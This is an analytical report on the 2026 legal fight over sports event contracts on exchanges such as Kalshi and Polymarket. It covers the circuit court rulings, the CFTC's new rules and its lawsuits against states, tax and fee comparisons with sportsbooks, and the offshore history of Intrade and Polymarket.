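Nelson and Lee's example of a contract on the Las Vegas Raiders winning by more than 7.5 points shows how the rulings work. Suppose the contract costs 45 cents and a customer in Newark, New Jersey, wants to buy it.

Under Porter's opinion, the contract is a swap because the margin of victory is an event with potential economic consequences for sponsors and broadcasters. Kalshi is a DCM, so the CFTC has exclusive jurisdiction over the trade. New Jersey's gambling law may not interfere with trading on a DCM, and an injunction bars state officials from enforcing it against Kalshi's sports contracts. The customer can therefore buy the contract even though Kalshi has no New Jersey gambling license.

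Suppose the customer is in Las Vegas. Under Nelson and Lee's opinion, the margin of victory is an outcome, not an event, and its economic consequences are too remote, so the contract is probably not a swap. The exclusive jurisdiction therefore does not apply, and Kalshi needs a Nevada license. When the ruling came out on August 28, 2026, Levy (2026) reported in *Federal appeals court panel gives Nevada a win in its fight* that Kalshi's sports, entertainment and election trading was blocked in Nevada, though the customer can still bet on the Raiders at a casino.

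The customer would get the same result in Columbus, Ohio, as in Las Vegas, and for an additional reason. The Sixth Circuit held that Ohio may apply its gambling laws even if the contract is a swap.

New Jersey bans betting on its own college teams, so sportsbooks there may not take bets on a game played by Rutgers, the state university, but the exchange can sell a contract on it in Newark. In Las Vegas, sportsbooks can take bets on the game, but the exchange may not sell the contract without a license. The contract, its price and the risk to the buyer are the same in both cities.

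### What a preliminary ruling decides

The Supreme Court held in 1981 that a court's findings and legal conclusions at the preliminary injunction stage do not bind it at trial. A trial could produce better evidence on questions that judges have mostly answered by reading the statute, such as whether any business hedges with sports contracts, how much a separate state market would cost, and whether the CFTC would enforce its access rule against an exchange that left a state.

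Porter's ruling is especially easy to overread because the "reasonable chance" he required need only be "significantly better than negligible." But he also wrote, without qualification, that "both field and conflict preemption apply." A later judge in New Jersey would probably treat the appeals court's interpretation of the statute as settled, but could point to the lower standard if the facts turned out differently.

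The courts also differed on harm and fairness, which they must consider before granting an injunction. Porter accepted that New Jersey's threat of penalties could make Kalshi lose business and goodwill, and noted that a trading partner had already refused to list Kalshi's contracts in the state. Nelson and Lee thought Kalshi had largely caused its own losses by expanding its sports business while knowing that the contracts raised problems under state law.

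The Third Circuit's decisions bind federal trial judges in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, but state courts there do not have to follow its interpretation of federal law. The New Jersey injunction does not apply to officials in Pennsylvania and Delaware, although a federal judge in either state would probably grant Kalshi a similar one.

Law360's *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling* reports that Kalshi asked the full Sixth Circuit in October 2026 to review its loss there, arguing that recent CFTC proposals "substantially undermine" the ruling. A new CFTC rule could also weaken the part of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning that depends on Rule 40.11, including Judge Lee's concurrence. New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to take its case. Katten notes that the Court could resolve the disagreement among the courts now or wait for a case with a fuller record.

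## The CFTC's new rules and its lawsuits against the states

In September 2025 the CFTC's staff told exchanges to prepare for state enforcement against sports contracts. Nine months later the agency was suing several states, arguing that they had no power over those contracts, and by December 2026 it was writing that position into its rules. In most of the year's rulings, courts interpreted a statute that the CFTC had never applied to sports contracts by rule. The new rules could change some of those results, but only if judges accept that an agency may decide the question.

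### From a proposed ban to court briefs

In 2024 the CFTC proposed to treat every event contract on gaming, war or another subject listed in the Special Rule as contrary to the public interest. The CFTC (2026) withdrew the proposal on February 4, 2026. It withdrew the staff's warning letter the same month. PRIA's *Event Contracts; Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Action*, a summary from a policy-tracking service, lists state enforcement and the lawsuits over jurisdiction and the meaning of "gaming" among the reasons for withdrawing the proposal.

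The agency could change course quickly because one person ran it. Congress gave the CFTC five seats, but in March 2026 its chairman, Michael Selig, was the only commissioner and could adopt rules alone, according to Parameter's *CFTC Launches Formal Regulation Framework for Kalshi Polymarket and Coinbase Prediction Markets*. Two commissioners had dissented from the 2023 review of Kalshi's election contracts, but nobody was left to dissent from Selig's decisions.

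In February 2026 the CFTC filed a brief in the Ninth Circuit supporting Crypto.com against Nevada. To support its claim that contracts on sporting events are swaps, it argued that the events "generate billions of dollars in economic activity." It later filed briefs in the Sixth Circuit and in Massachusetts, which had sued Kalshi in state court.

The CFTC set out its view of preemption most fully in the June 2026 proposal that led to its December rule. It called preemption the "primary goal" of the 1974 grant of exclusive jurisdiction and quoted Senator Carl Curtis, who said that year that Congress had removed some limiting words from the bill "to assure that Federal preemption is complete." This is better historical evidence than anything Kalshi has found in the 2010 debates. But Curtis was talking about futures, 36 years before Congress added swaps to the grant, and his remark, like Senator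 Lincoln's about the Super Bowl, came from only one senator.

The agency also argued that Congress makes its exceptions explicitly, as it did for onions and box office receipts, and does not leave courts or states to infer others. This argument helps the agency if a sports contract is a swap or a future, but it doesn't help show that a sports contract is either.

### The suits

By June 2026 the CFTC had taken court action involving eight states: Arizona, Connecticut, Illinois, Minnesota, New Mexico, New York, Rhode Island and Wisconsin. The list comes from *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection with the Special Rule*, a memorandum by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The agency later sued Utah.

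The federal government has an advantage over an exchange in these suits because it can sue a state itself in federal court. The Eleventh Amendment generally bars companies from doing this, so an exchange has to sue state officials instead. The United States sued Arizona in *Arizona v. United States*, the immigration case on field preemption.

Whether the CFTC or an exchange brings the lawsuit matters more once a state files criminal charges. In *Younger v. Harris* (1971), the Supreme Court told federal judges not to interfere, except in unusual circumstances, with a state prosecution that has already begun, so a company facing charges usually has to raise preemption as a defense in state court. Several appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, have held that *Younger* does not apply when the United States is the plaintiff. The CFTC can therefore ask a federal judge to stop a prosecution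 that Kalshi could not stop on its own. A judgment for the agency could also protect every DCM, not only the one charged.

None of the nine states is in the Third Circuit, where Kalshi won. Arizona is the only one in a circuit whose appeals court had ruled on sports contracts by November 17, 2026, and that court, the Ninth Circuit, had ruled for Nevada. A federal trial judge in Arizona must follow that ruling, even though the CFTC was not a party to the Nevada case, unless something has changed since. A new rule might count.

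In Illinois and Wisconsin, the CFTC can rely on the Seventh Circuit's 1992 decision in the soybean case, a very favorable precedent, although it concerned ordinary futures. In Connecticut and New York, it cites a 1980 opinion in which the Second Circuit stated that the CEA "preempts the application of state law," but a trial judge in New York has rejected Kalshi's preemption arguments. No comparable precedent binds the judges in Minnesota, New Mexico, Rhode Island or Utah.

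The CFTC's lawsuits do not make its interpretation more authoritative, because courts have long declined to defer to positions that an agency adopts for litigation. The CFTC needs to issue a rule for judges to give its view special weight.

### What the states did in return

States can also choose the forum. Massachusetts sued Kalshi in state court in September 2025, before Kalshi could sue the state in federal court. State judges can decide preemption without following the Third Circuit, and only the U.S. Supreme Court can reverse Massachusetts's highest court. That probably explains why the CFTC filed a brief in that court.

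Utah went further and brought criminal charges against Kalshi, then dropped them after Kalshi stopped offering sports contracts in the state. All of this had happened by early December 2026. The outcome helps Utah but sets no precedent, because dropping the charges left the preemption defense undecided. It also weakens Kalshi's argument to the Fourth Circuit that it could not obey both Maryland's law and the federal rule on impartial access, since Kalshi left Utah's sports market and kept its federal license. Kalshi can reply that a company facing prosecution may leave a state without conceding that the state had the right to make it leave.

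Tribes have objected in the rulemaking. In June 2026 the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) jointly asked for comments on what the term "swap" should cover (CFTC and SEC, 2026). ITOGC, a tribal gaming regulator, answered that the agencies must reject any reading that covers sports betting, to keep federal exchanges from becoming "online gambling platforms."

### The rules of 2026

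The CFTC's formal actions during the year stood as follows in early December:

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| February 4 | The 2024 proposal to ban gaming contracts | Withdrawn |
| October 9 | Licensed sportsbook and casino bets are not swaps | In force since October 19, as an interim final rule |
| October 9 | Certain event contracts are swaps | Proposed |
| November 23 | Data that exchanges report on event contracts | Final |
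| December 3 | Advertising and other protections for retail customers | Proposed |
| December 4 | How the CFTC applies the Special Rule | Final, in force 60 days after publication |

The November rule creates a separate way to report trades in fully collateralized contracts, in which traders put up their full possible loss in advance (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). It has little bearing on the dispute with the states, but the other three rules on this list that directly concern event contracts do bear on it.

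### The exclusion for licensed sportsbooks

The CFTC's October interim final rule addresses the objection that Kalshi's reading of the statute would turn ordinary sportsbook bets into illegal swaps. According to VitalLaw's legal news report *CFTC* (2026), the agency blamed "widespread confusion" about this and accused some states of having "exploited" it.

A transaction has to pass two tests to qualify for the exclusion:

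- **The provider.** A state or tribal gaming authority must supervise the company, and state or tribal law must regulate the transaction as gaming.
- **The product.** Participants must not trade it on a market where many buyers and sellers meet, and the two sides must not negotiate it individually. This is the account in The Stochastic Parrot's *Two CFTC Swap Rules* (2026), an article written by an AI system, which adds that the agency's press release left both tests out.

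The $150 bet at −150 passes both tests because Nevada licenses the sportsbook and the customer can only accept or decline the posted price. An interest rate swap that a company negotiates with its bank fails both. A 60-cent contract on Kalshi also fails both, because no state supervises the exchange and traders set the price among themselves.

Under the exclusion, a state-licensed betting exchange that matches customers with one another would pass the test for providers but fail the test for products. Its trades would not qualify, even though a state gambling regulator supervises all of them. Two neighbors who bet on a ping-pong match would fail the test for providers because neither has a license. The exclusion therefore does not cover Judge Roth's example, and the CFTC would have to say that such a bet was never a swap.

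The CFTC says roughly that sportsbook bets are not swaps. Selig described the rule as "codifying" a limit that already existed. If so, sportsbooks' customers have not been breaking federal law since Dodd-Frank took effect. VitalLaw summarizes five reasons for the agency's position. Casino bets are bilateral deals at a price set by the house, and no clearinghouse (a firm that guarantees both sides of a trade) takes them over. Nothing indicates that Congress meant to include them, states and tribes have traditionally regulated them, and nobody in the derivatives business calls them swaps.

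Some of the CFTC's reasons describe real differences, but few come from the definition of a swap. Before 2010 most swaps were bilateral deals with no clearinghouse, and those were the swaps Congress most wanted to regulate. The last three reasons apply almost as well to a contract on a football game, so a state could cite the CFTC's own list in its brief to argue that such a contract isn't a swap. Nothing indicates that Congress meant to include these contracts either, states have traditionally regulated betting on games, and hardly anybody called the contracts swaps before exchanges began to sell them.

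The 2012 exclusion for insurance is the agency's best precedent. It too depends partly on whether a state regulates the seller, so the CFTC can point out that it has separated economically similar products by their regulator before, and that nobody thought this improper. VitalLaw notes that the October rule ignores the economic reality of a transaction, which makes it easy to apply.

### Writing event contracts into the definition

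On the same day, the CFTC proposed to define certain event contracts as swaps, including contracts on sports, politics, culture and the weather. Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment On Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) reproduces the announcement. Selig called the contracts "commodity derivatives squarely within the CFTC's regulatory remit." Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the aim as confirming that prediction markets are outside state authority.

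The CFTC (2026) had been more cautious in March 2026, when it wrote only that the contracts "may fall within" the definition in a notice asking for comments. Between March and October it lost in the Ninth Circuit, where the question decided the case, and in the Sixth. The proposal came six weeks after the first ruling and two weeks after the second.

Including weather contracts in the list makes the proposal look more like ordinary derivatives regulation than it is. The Stochastic Parrot, citing the proposal's figures, reports that sports make up about 80% of monthly trading in event contracts, politics 0.7% and weather 0.3%.

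The CFTC also kept open other grounds for the same jurisdiction. It noted that some event contracts may be futures, which the exclusive grant also covers. In June it had pointed to another clause of the swap definition, which covers options based on the value of "quantitative measures, or other financial or economic interests." A final score is a quantity, but the words "other financial or economic interests" suggest that Congress meant financial measures. A court that found a touchdown too remote from commerce under the event prong would probably reach the same conclusion about a point total under this clause.

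A proposed rule is not binding. The CFTC must first consider the comments and issue a final version, and it may change the text or drop it, as it dropped the 2024 proposal.

### The December 4 rule

The CFTC's final rule of December 4, 2026, amends Rule 40.11, which carries out the Special Rule. The law firm Akin Gump's summary of the June proposal, *CFTC Proposes New Framework for Regulating Prediction Markets*, reads the old text as a ban on all gaming contracts, as several judges have. The amended rule replaces any automatic ban with a review of each contract.

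The CFTC first decides whether the contract involves a listed activity. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, a newsletter for investors, explains that a contract now "involves" an activity only if something that happens in the activity determines the payment. This is close to the reading Judge Cobb adopted in 2024. So a contract on a baseball game would not involve unlawful activity even if Ohio banned trading it. This weakens the states' argument from the Special Rule's mention of state law.

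The June proposal also defined gaming to include sports and other games in the ordinary sense of the word, but not elections or awards. Contracts on control of Congress, which the CFTC banned in 2012 and again in 2023, would therefore fall outside the Special Rule's gaming category. By including sports contracts, the agency accepts that they involve gaming and reserves the power to ban them one by one.

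If a contract involves a listed activity, the CFTC decides whether it is contrary to the public interest. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), a report from a cryptocurrency news site, says the agency will weigh benefits such as hedging and price discovery against the risks of manipulation and inside information. The June proposal also listed the exchange's ability to police the contract. The earlier economic purpose test required hedging, but hedging is now one factor among several, so a contract that nobody uses to hedge can still pass if its price is informative.

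The agency is more likely to allow sports contracts that depend on many people's combined efforts, such as a final score or a season's standings, because no single player can easily fix them. It is warier of contracts on individual actions within a game, since a gambler can more easily pay one player to fake an injury than pay a whole team to lose. A CFTC opinion article that Mondo Visione carried in June 2026 lists the contracts the agency considers most dangerous: those on player injuries, officiating, fights between players, sports below college level and casino-style games of chance.

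Most of the existing market is therefore safe from the rule. According to Gayed, the CFTC counted about $6 billion of trading in sports contracts in December 2025, across 1.55 million customer accounts. Another $545 million of trading was in combination contracts, which resemble sportsbook parlays (bets that pay only if several results all occur).

The rule also requires a review to begin within ten days of the listing and limits it to 90 days. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the review in the June version counts as concluded if the agency issues no order against the contract, and the contract stays on the market.

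The December 3 proposal on retail customers would add protections that the states say are missing. Gayed reports that it would restrict advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses and the use of credit cards to fund accounts. State regulators impose similar rules on sportsbooks. If the CFTC adopts the proposal, Kalshi can argue that federal law protects the public and leaves no gap for the states to fill. The proposal would also restrict bookmaker-style displays of odds, which would make the contracts look less like bets without changing what they pay.

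The December 4 rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so no earlier than February 2027. Until then, the 2011 version of the regulation remains in force. Several judges read that version as prohibiting the contracts that the CFTC is suing states for banning.

### Can the agency define its way to a win?

For forty years, an agency had a good chance of winning a dispute like this one by issuing a rule. Under the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision of 1984, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, and after 2005 an agency could replace an interpretation that a court had already adopted. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. They may treat an agency's view as informative, especially if the agency adopted it around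 the time Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since.

The CFTC's view of sports contracts does poorly by that standard, because the agency adopted it about 15 years after Dodd-Frank and in 2024 proposed to ban the contracts it now defends. But the CFTC assumed in that proposal that it had jurisdiction over the contracts, since it could not otherwise have banned them, and it made the same assumption in its 2012 Nadex order and its 2021 review of ErisX. The agency has changed its mind much more about whether the contracts are desirable than about whether it regulates them.

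*Loper Bright* also has an exception for statutes that expressly delegate the power to define a term, and the power to "further define" a swap fits it unusually well. Under this exception, a judge checks whether the agency stayed within the delegation and reasoned sensibly, not whether it chose the best definition. The CFTC therefore has a better claim to judicial respect here than most agencies do on most questions.

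It may still fail, for several reasons.

The word "further" implies that Congress had already defined the term, and an agency that refines a definition cannot contradict it. If Nelson and Lee are right that a team's victory is not an event and has no inherent economic consequence, a rule that calls the contract a swap contradicts the statute's definition. If the statute's words allow either reading, the agency may choose between them. The rule's validity therefore depends on how much discretion a judge thinks the statute leaves, and courts already disagreed about that before there was any rule.

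Another provision of Dodd-Frank, section 721(c), requires the CFTC to further define "swap" to include transactions structured to evade the law. A state could argue that Congress expected the CFTC to use this power to add transactions of that kind. Nobody lists a contract on a federal exchange to evade the CEA. If Kalshi's contracts avoid any law, it is state gambling law.

The CFTC and the SEC have the power to further define "swap" jointly, in consultation with the Federal Reserve. They issued the June request for comments together, but the CFTC issued the October rules alone. A challenger could object that it had no authority to do so. The CFTC might answer that section 721(b) lets it define by rule any term that the 2010 law added to the CEA, including "swap". No court appears to have decided whether the CFTC can use that general power to avoid the joint procedure.

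## What companies gained by changing category or country

A company that sells bets on games can avoid a state's gambling rules by changing the product's legal category or by moving the business abroad. Kalshi used its federal license to change the category. Polymarket moved abroad in 2022 and returned at the end of 2025 with a federal license it had bought. Critics call both moves regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing a category or location for its lighter rules while the activity stays much the same.

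### What a sportsbook owes and what an exchange owes

Every state writes its own gambling law, so the sportsbook column below can only give examples:

| | State-licensed sportsbook | Federally licensed exchange (DCM) |
|---|---|---|
| License fee | $10 million once in Pennsylvania; $750,000 a year in Tennessee | No comparable fee |
| Gambling tax | 51% of revenue in New York; 6.75% in Nevada | None |
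| Minimum age | 21 in most states | 18 at Kalshi |
| States reached | Only those that license it | All 50, unless a court or prosecutor intervenes |
| Addiction | State rules, such as lists on which gamblers can bar themselves | No uniform federal requirement |
| Integrity | State limits on what customers may bet on | Federal duties to prevent manipulation and watch trading |

The CFTC charges little for a license, but a company in a hurry may pay a lot to buy an exchange that already has one. Polymarket bought the licensed exchange QCEX for $112 million, according to Blask, a gambling data company. That is about the cost of eleven Pennsylvania licenses, though QCEX also came with a clearinghouse and, in principle, the right to operate nationwide.

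Even people who follow the industry closely have criticized the age limit. In *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?*, Gouker (2026) urged Kalshi to raise its minimum age for sports. He wrote a day after the New York City Council released the first findings of its inquiry into prediction markets, on November 24, 2026. The council's investigators reported deceptive marketing aimed at young users, who also lost disproportionately more than older ones.

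Hooshidary adds that federal law does not uniformly require exchanges to verify ages, help problem gamblers or settle disputes in any particular way, so practices vary by platform. The protections the CFTC proposed on December 3, 2026, would narrow this gap if the agency adopts them.

Federal integrity rules for exchanges are not obviously lighter than the states' gambling rules. The CEA requires exchanges to prevent manipulation, and Dechert notes that CFTC staff has also suggested ways for them to work with sports bodies. Federal law can also apply to insiders, and K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) devotes a section to insider-dealing cases that the CFTC and the Justice Department have coordinated. State regulators can forbid the bets that worry them, as New Jersey does with bets on its own college teams. The leagues have not settled on a view. Major League Baseball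 sent its players a memo forbidding them to trade baseball contracts, but it has also signed a partnership with Polymarket.

The largest difference is in reach. Kalshi set out to serve every state, even those, such as Texas, where no sportsbook may operate. It has since lost some states, including Nevada and Utah. But *CFTC impartial-access order lands in state-ban fight* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the CFTC ordered exchanges to stop restricting customers by state within 30 days. *CFTC Tells Prediction Exchanges to End State Geofencing* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a slightly softer order, under which an exchange must stop or explain why it will not, and notes that the agency's interpretation does not mention state courts. An exchange under a court order could presumably cite that order as its explanation.

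### Who keeps the tax on $100 million of bets

The game from the opening section, which a sportsbook prices at −150 for the favorite and +130 for the underdog, illustrates the tax difference. Suppose New Yorkers stake $100 million on such games, divided so that the sportsbook pays out $96.64 million whichever team wins and keeps $3.36 million. New York takes 51% of that, or $1.71 million. The federal government collects a 0.25% excise tax on legal wagers, or $250,000. The sportsbook has $1.40 million left for staff, advertising and shareholders.

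Suppose the same people put $60 million into "yes" contracts at 60 cents and $40 million into "no" contracts at 40 cents. Under the standard formula that Kalshi published in 2025, the fee per contract is 7 cents × *P* × (1 − *P*), where *P* is the price in dollars. The fee is 1.68 cents at either price. The trader who accepts a posted price pays it, and the trader who posted the price pays little or nothing.

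What the exchange earns therefore depends on who is on the other side. If the customers trade with one another, their money creates 100 million pairs of contracts, one trader in each pair pays, and the exchange collects $1.68 million. If they all accept prices posted by market makers, they buy 200 million contracts between them, everyone pays, and the exchange collects $3.36 million:

| | New York sportsbook | Exchange, customers trade with one another | Exchange, customers trade with market makers |
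|---|---|---|---|
| Company's revenue | $3.36 million | $1.68 million | $3.36 million |
| State gambling tax | $1.71 million | $0 | $0 |
| Federal excise tax | $0.25 million | $0 | $0 |
| Left for the company | $1.40 million | $1.68 million | $3.36 million |

When customers trade with one another, they pay half as much as at the sportsbook, and the exchange still ends up slightly ahead of the sportsbook. In effect, the money that would have gone to state tax goes to the customers. When customers trade with market makers, they pay the same as at the sportsbook, and the exchange keeps the money that would have gone to tax. Casual customers who tap "buy" at the price on the screen mostly trade with market makers, who also earn something from the gap between buying and selling prices.

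The example uses plain bets on one game, but sportsbooks make more on parlays. American sportsbooks have recently kept about 9% of what customers stake on all bets. On $100 million that is $9 million in revenue, of which New York would take $4.59 million. In Nevada, the tax on the plain bets above would be only about $227,000, so the federal label would save a company very little there. In Texas there is no tax to save, and the label is valuable because it lets a company enter the market.

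### How fast the exchanges grew

Kalshi and Polymarket together handled about $24 billion of trading in April 2026, up from under $5 billion the previous September, as Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* reports. A later analysis, *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026), also counted Polymarket's new American exchange and put the total at $26 billion in May and $53 billion in July, when the soccer World Cup ended. Exploding Topics, a site that tracks online trends, uses another data provider's count and puts October trading on Kalshi alone at $98.2 billion.

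These totals overstate how much customers spend on the exchanges. Pew's figures count each contract at the $1 it might pay, not at the price the buyer paid. Someone who buys 250 contracts at 60 cents spends $150 but adds $250 to the volume, and adds another $250 by selling them at halftime. A sportsbook would record a single bet of $150. The April figure is therefore not comparable with the $14 billion a month that Americans bet at legal sportsbooks in 2025, which Pew sets beside it. DefiLlama's *Are Prediction Markets Still Hot?* shows how much the counting method matters, putting the two companies' combined volume for July at $19.06 billion, little more than a third of Radde's figure.

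Every count shows that Kalshi's trading grew and that sports caused the growth. Politics made up 90% of Kalshi's trading in October and November 2024, before it offered sports contracts. Sports have accounted for 39% of trading on Polymarket's foreign exchange since July 2024, about half their share on Kalshi, but Polymarket has also shifted towards sports. In July 2026, during the World Cup, sports made up 78.3% of Kalshi's volume and 82.4% of Polymarket's, according to figures that Exploding Topics credits to Pew. Investors valued Kalshi at $22 billion in its latest funding round as of July 2026.

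### The sportsbooks that followed

Once the contracts were on sale, companies with no history in derivatives wanted to sell them too. By March 2026, Robinhood and the sportsbooks FanDuel, DraftKings and Fanatics had entered the business or announced that they would, according to Hooshidary. Mondaq's *CFTC issues parallel actions on prediction markets* reports that applications for DCM licenses more than doubled in a year.

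Sportsbooks that offer sports contracts risk their state licenses. Regulators in Ohio, Michigan and Arizona warned their licensees in 2025 that offering the contracts could count against them. DraftKings and FanDuel responded by selling sports contracts first in states that had not legalized sports betting, while still taking ordinary bets where they were licensed. A customer in Dallas could buy a contract on the Cowboys from the same company that took bets on them in New Jersey. The CFTC's order on access makes this split by state harder to maintain for any company that runs its own exchange, as DraftKings now does.

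DraftKings has gone furthest. Its chief executive, Jason Robins, said in October 2026 that its exchange, DKeX, was the third largest in the United States, with 3.57% of trading, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings DKeX Ranks Third Among Prediction Exchanges* (2026). Tupikova's *DraftKings Cuts Profit Guidance as Predictions Spend Rises* (2026) reports that the company lowered its revenue and profit forecasts for the year after raising its spending on predictions. PYMNTS's *DraftKings Stock Plunges 20%* (2026) puts the company's bet on prediction markets at $700 million, and adds that the law may not let it serve the same customers with the same products two years from now.

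FanDuel has been more hesitant, according to *DraftKings ready to go on 'offence' vs. prediction rivals* (Rybaltowski, 2026). Its American revenue rose 6% to $1.45 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and sports betting rose 4%, as Covers' *FanDuel Revenue Up 6% Despite Unfavorable Sports Results in Q3* (2026) reports. Exchange trading had grown to several times its size in the preceding year, so most of it probably did not come from FanDuel's sportsbook. Some must have come from states where FanDuel could not take bets, and some from professional firms trading with one another. Still, 4% is slow growth for an industry that is only eight years old in most of the country.

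### Is it arbitrage?

The case for calling it arbitrage starts with how similar sports contracts are to sports bets. Most Americans see no difference between them, according to research that Front Office Sports reported early in the 2025 football season. When Massachusetts attorney general Andrea Campbell sued Kalshi, she pointed out that sports made up more than 75% of its trading in the first half of 2025, and that it made a larger share of its money from sports than DraftKings or FanDuel did. DraftKings is perhaps the best evidence, because it is hard to find another name for selling the same outcome as a bet in one state and as a derivative in the next, depending on each state's law.

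Defenders of the exchanges answer that customers get a better deal, which is partly right. An exchange that earns a fee on every trade has no reason to turn away people who win, whereas sportsbooks commonly cut the stakes they will accept from successful bettors. Customers who post their own prices and wait can also trade very cheaply. The argument is weaker for everyone else. In the example above, customers who accept the posted price pay as much as they would at a sportsbook. They also have to be right more often than the person on the other side of the trade, who may be a professional, and they can lose to professionals as reliably as they would to a sportsbook. The New York City Council's investigators found "highly disproportionate net losses" among individual accounts compared with institutional ones.

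Defenders of event contracts also argue that the markets provide information. *Trading on Tomorrow* (2026), by the law firm Katten and the economic consulting firm NERA, describes the markets as turning collective opinion into probabilities, while acknowledging that those probabilities reflect traders' preferences as well as the truth. A market on the next inflation figure may well give the public information it could not easily get elsewhere, but a market on a sports game adds little because sportsbooks have published odds on games for decades.

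Defenders also point to hedging, but examples from sport are scarce. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*, writes that companies are exploring the markets to hedge their risks, and links to a report on a Spanish soccer club accused of staking $600,000 on Kalshi on its own relegation. Relegation costs a club a great deal of money, so such a trade makes sense as a hedge, but it also gives the club a reason to lose.

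The last defense is that exchanges answer to a federal regulator, and this one has substance, since a licensed exchange has continuing duties that an illegal bookmaker does not. But Congress and the CFTC designed those duties for markets in which the main dangers are manipulation and default, and they do little to protect a 19-year-old who cannot stop betting. An exchange's rules are stricter than a sportsbook's in some respects, but they are lighter on tax, age, addiction and territory, the areas where rules cost a gambling company the most money.

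The charge of arbitrage mostly fails for contracts on elections, inflation or the weather, because few states offered a legal betting market that those contracts could undercut. The charge fits sports contracts well, but that does not decide whether they are lawful, since Congress may choose to give a product lighter rules.

### Intrade

To change category, a company needs a regulator willing to grant it a license. For years, American event contracts had little success because of severe legal restrictions and thin trading, according to *Wisdom of Crowds* (2026), a Georgetown University paper. Companies that wanted ordinary American customers without those restrictions went abroad.

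The best known was Intrade, which operated from Dublin and was owned by Trade Exchange Network. It let people trade on elections, economic figures and news events. A sister site, TradeSports, sold contracts on games about twenty years before Kalshi did. During American presidential campaigns, journalists quoted Intrade's prices as they would quote polls.

In 2005 the CFTC found that the parent company had sold Americans options on the prices of commodities such as gold and oil, which federal law allowed only on licensed exchanges. The agency fined the company $150,000 and ordered it to keep Americans from trading these contracts. The company continued to serve Americans in its other markets.

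In November 2012, three weeks after a presidential election that had brought Intrade much attention, the CFTC sued the company. It alleged that from 2007 to 2012 Intrade had again let Americans trade contracts on the price of gold, economic statistics and acts of war, in breach of the 2005 order. That same day, Intrade told its American customers to close their accounts. It stopped all trading in March 2013, citing financial irregularities that auditors had found.

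The irregularities make it hard to attribute Intrade's whole collapse to the lawsuit, but losing American customers probably hurt, since the contracts that had made the company famous were about American politics. The agency sued seven years after the fine, and being based in Dublin did not protect the company. Intrade took deposits through ordinary banks, had known managers, and evidently thought it had something to lose.

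### Polymarket abroad and at home

Polymarket began in 2020 as a New York company whose market ran on a blockchain (a shared ledger kept by many computers) and took payment in cryptocurrency. In January 2022 the CFTC found that it had been selling event contracts to Americans without a license. Polymarket paid a $1.4 million penalty and agreed to wind down the markets that broke the law. It then continued as an offshore exchange, closed to Americans at least officially.

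The company blocked visitors with U.S. internet addresses. A virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else, gets around that kind of block for a few dollars a month. Customers who connect a cryptocurrency wallet also do not have to give a name.

*Americans Are Trading Billions of Dollars on Polymarket's Banned Offshore Platform* (2026) reports an estimate by the Rutgers statistician Harry Crane that Americans accounted for about 30% of trading on Polymarket's foreign exchange between May 2025 and April 2026, although it was closed to them. That share amounts to between $10.6 billion and $26.7 billion. Crane worked from trades that appeared to come from the United States, and noted that many of the busiest markets concerned American elections and sports. The range is wide because a wallet does not show its owner's nationality.

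Federal agents searched the home of Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, in November 2024, a week after the presidential election. In July 2025 the Justice Department and the CFTC ended their investigations without charging anyone, and within days Polymarket announced that it was buying QCEX, which had received its DCM license that month. Bloomberg Law's *State Courts Up the Ante on Kalshi's Preemption Gamble* (2025) reports that Kalshi's court victories had also encouraged Polymarket to return to the United States. In December 2025, a CFTC staff letter removed a condition that had kept brokers from bringing customers to the exchange, according to Dechert.

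Polymarket now runs an American exchange, which takes dollars and lists a much narrower range of contracts under the CFTC's supervision, and a foreign one, which takes cryptocurrency and remains outside that supervision. *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (Sweet, 2026) reports that executives say they have walled the two off. Sweet also quotes Todd Phillips of the Roosevelt Institute: "Polymarket International is where anything goes." She reports allegations of insider trading on the foreign exchange, including one about 50 new accounts that bet on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran shortly before the president announced it.

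The American exchange dropped its waiting list in May 2026, and the balance between the two has since reversed:

| 2026 | Foreign exchange | American exchange |
|---|---|---|
| April | $9 billion | $1.3 billion |
| June | $10.8 billion | $3.5 billion |
| July | $7.9 billion | $5 billion |
| October | $5.2 billion | $14.8 billion |

The April figures come from Pew, the June figures from Blask and the July figures from The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July* (2026). The October figures come from Exploding Topics, which uses a different tracker, and the foreign figure covers the 30 days to November 2.

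The Block attributes the shift to Americans who had been getting around the foreign exchange's block on US users and could now trade legally. That must be part of the explanation, but it seems to be the smaller part. If Crane's 30% figure is right, Americans made up about $3.2 billion of the foreign exchange's trading in June. Even if all of that had moved, it would explain only about 28% of the $11.3 billion that the American exchange gained by October. Most of the rest was probably new trading, helped by the start of the football season. Trading on the foreign exchange fell by $5.6 billion, more than its American users could account for, so the end of the World Cup must have mattered too.

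While Polymarket operated abroad, its American legal trouble was with the CFTC, but returning to the United States exposed it to state regulators. In January 2026 Nevada's gaming regulator sued the company's American affiliate for operating without a state license, and a court temporarily barred the affiliate from offering event contracts there. In November 2026 Polymarket said that the futures industry's self-regulatory body had approved an affiliate as a broker, though the affiliate needed a further CFTC approval before it could operate, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Says NFA Approved PM Derivatives as FCM*.

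### What stopped offshore operators

Well before Polymarket existed, governments had tried four tools against gambling sites with foreign addresses: payment controls, geographic blocking, prosecution and offers of a license.

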